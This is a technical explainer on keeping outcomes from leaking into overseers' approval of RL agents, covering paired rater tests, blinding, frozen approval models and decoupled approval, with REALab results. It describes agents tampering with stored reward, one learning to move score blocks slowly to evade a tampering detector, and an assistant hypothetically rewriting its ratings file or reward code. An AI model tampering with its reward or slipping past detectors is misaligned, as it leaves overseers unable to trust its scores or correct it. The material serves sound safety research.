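None of these experiments measures how much human raters' scores depend on outcomes. A paired test could, but the version described here is a proposal that nobody seems to have tried on raters of AI agents.

Two groups of raters see the same action in the same situation. One group learns that the action led to a good result (a reward of +1), and the other that it led to a bad one (a reward of −1). Each rater should see only one version, because people who see both may remember their first answer and repeat it, as many students did in Baron and Hershey's research.

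In the formula for blended approval from the loan example, a rating is $(1-w)J + wR$, where $J$ is the rater's own judgement and $R$ is the result. Both groups judge the same action, so $J$ cancels and the average ratings differ by

$$\big[(1-w)J + w\big] - \big[(1-w)J - w\big] = 2w$$

A gap of 0.3 means that $w = 0.15$, just above one seventh (about 0.143), the weight at which training in the loan example begins to favour a slanted summary. The calculation assumes that ratings and rewards share a scale, so the developer should convert the ratings as it does for training.

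Finding some leakage takes few ratings, but showing that it is below a threshold can take a great many. Suppose ratings of the same version vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $n$ ratings per version, the standard error of the gap is $0.5\sqrt{2/n}$. For a difference of $\Delta$ to be twice the standard error, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{2}{\Delta^2}$$

| What the developer wants to tell apart | $\Delta$ | Ratings needed per version |
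|---|---|---|
| A gap of 0.3 from no gap | 0.3 | 23 |
| A gap of 0.3 from the gap at the one-seventh threshold | 0.014 | 9,800 |
| No gap from the gap at the threshold for a nearly invisible slant ($w = 1/301$) | 0.0066 | About 45,300 |

Given the last row, a developer worried about hacks that the overseer can barely see would do better to hide results from raters than to try to prove that the results hardly influence them. The weight $w$ may also vary between actions. Raters probably rely on results most when an action puzzles them, so a test made up of easy cases could underestimate $w$.

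The test also misses leakage that doesn't come from a result shown to the rater. A reward model trained on past outcomes would pass, because it scores a new action without being given a result. A rater who copies a market price would also pass. So would raters who have learned from experience to like slanted summaries, since both groups would share the preference, and raters whose instructions the developer chose because those instructions led to more reward.

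To catch these routes, a developer would have to change what the actions lead to and check whether the approval changes too. In the loan task, they could reverse the link between nationality and label, so that every Welsh applicant in the data is rejected and every English one is accepted. They would then rebuild the source of approval from the new data and score the same summaries again. An overseer who judges only whether a summary is fair would give the same scores, while a model trained on outcomes would probably start to score gloomy summaries of Welsh applicants higher. This test is harder to run on people, who would need months of new experience.

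The earlier test with swapped nationalities shows whether the trained agent uses nationality, but not whether it learned to do so from the approval.

### Timing, blinding and freezing

The most direct safeguard is to have the overseer score an action before it has any results. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this in which the agent sends a person a description of its proposed action and acts only after the person has scored it. The action's consequences therefore can't affect its score, and the developer can block any action that scores too low.

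Uesato and colleagues consider early rating impractical because the agent must wait for a person at every step. It also prevents the overseer from using immediate results that MONA allows, such as the wrong web page loading after a mistaken click. Forecasts and memories of earlier episodes can still influence the score. Early rating also doesn't repair a scoring system that an earlier action has damaged.

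Blinding is faster because raters can score recordings of finished episodes, as long as the developer hides what came after each action. Raters can't react to a result they don't know, but nobody seems to have tested blinding on raters of AI agents.

Hiding outcomes from raters would take some care. To judge the tenth step of an episode, a rater needs to see the first nine and what they led to. If the same rater then scores the third step, they already know how it turned out. To avoid this, the developer could have raters work forwards and fix each score before seeing more, or give different steps to different people. The choice of episodes can also reveal the outcome, since hiding the endings achieves little if raters know that they receive only successful runs. And if the developer later tells raters how the episodes ended to improve their judgement, what they learn can bring outcomes back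 into their later scores.

Freezing the approval model prevents it from learning during the run which actions earn reward. This matters most when a developer would otherwise keep recalculating approval from the improving agent, or let a trusted model learn from results alongside the agent. But the model keeps anything it learned from outcomes before the freeze. Freezing also didn't prevent the hack in the loan roll-out.

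A frozen model also gives the agent a fixed target, so the agent can keep exploiting any error it finds to get approval. The model's scores also go out of date. Uesato and colleagues point out that approval should ideally reflect how the current agent would continue, which changes as it learns. An ambitious first step may be a bad idea until the agent has learned to follow it through. A developer could keep the model current without using recorded rewards by periodically updating it with fresh judgements from blinded raters.

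### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues' own method, decoupled approval, is meant to get the benefit of early rating without the wait. In each situation, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the overseer scores the other, called the query. Training then reinforces or discourages only the query.

Researchers designed decoupled approval to stop tampering. In an invented example, honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the system records next. If the overseer scores the action that the agent carried out, tampering receives 10 and beats honest work. Suppose instead that the agent chooses the action to be scored independently of the action it carries out, and chooses tampering half the time in each case. Whichever action is scored, the extra 10 is added half the time, so honest work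 averages $1 + 5 = 6$ and tampering averages $0 + 5 = 5$, which preserves honest work's lead of 1.

The general argument is short. Write $k$ for the query, $\delta(s,k)$ for the approval it deserves in situation $s$, and $c$ for the amount that the executed action adds to the score. Policy-gradient training, a common form of RL, changes the agent on average in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

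Here $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the change that makes the query more likely. The last term splits into two factors because the policy picks the query and the executed action independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. On average, then, the agent learns as if nobody had tampered with the scores. The proof requires $c$ to be the same whichever action the overseer is asked about.

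Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored score ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The table gives averages over two random seeds in a task where the agent also has to unlock a door.

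| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Short-sighted approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| The same, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Short-sighted approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| The same, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with scores that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval alone. Agents trained this way moved blocks they came across on the way to an apple but did not go out of their way to reach them. This fits the theorem about MONA's incentives. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, it lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably knocked into them by accident.

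Uesato and colleagues got worse results when they used ordinary RL with a penalty for tampering that a trained detector flagged. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector.

Decoupling blocks one route for outcome leakage fairly well. Unless the queried action happens to match the one taken, it is never carried out, so the overseer cannot see its result. Suppose the agent in the loan task writes two summaries of each application. One goes to the decision maker, and the overseer scores the other. If a correct decision makes the overseer more generous in general, every summary they might have been asked about would get the same increase in score, and the effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the overseer sees that an unfavorable summary led to a correct rejection and therefore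 gives a higher score to another unfavorable summary of the same applicant.

Decoupling doesn't restrict where the overseer's score comes from. In REALab, the approval came from a network that had learned to predict later reward. This did no harm because the network had trained on the true reward, but an equally accurate prediction of a flawed reward could teach the agent a hack. The score in the loan roll-out also depended on results, because the frozen model played out the episode from the summary being scored.

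The method also makes the overseer's job harder, because they have to judge an action without seeing even its immediate effect. Uesato and colleagues also think their assumption about $c$ is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action raises only the scores of queries about that same action, for example by persuading the overseer that it is a good idea.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah observed that decoupled approval requires fairly little of the overseer. If an assistant proposes to rewrite the file that stores its user's ratings, the overseer only has to notice that this wouldn't help the user, without having to recognise it as tampering. But an overseer who relied on a forecast that the rewrite would lead to excellent ratings could fail to notice even that.

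Shah also pointed out that the protection begins only after the agent has tried tampering, when training does not reinforce the attempt. REALab resets after each episode, so an early attempt does no lasting harm there. If a single action could do permanent damage, for example by rewriting the code that calculates the reward, a person would need to score the action before the agent takes it and be able to stop it.
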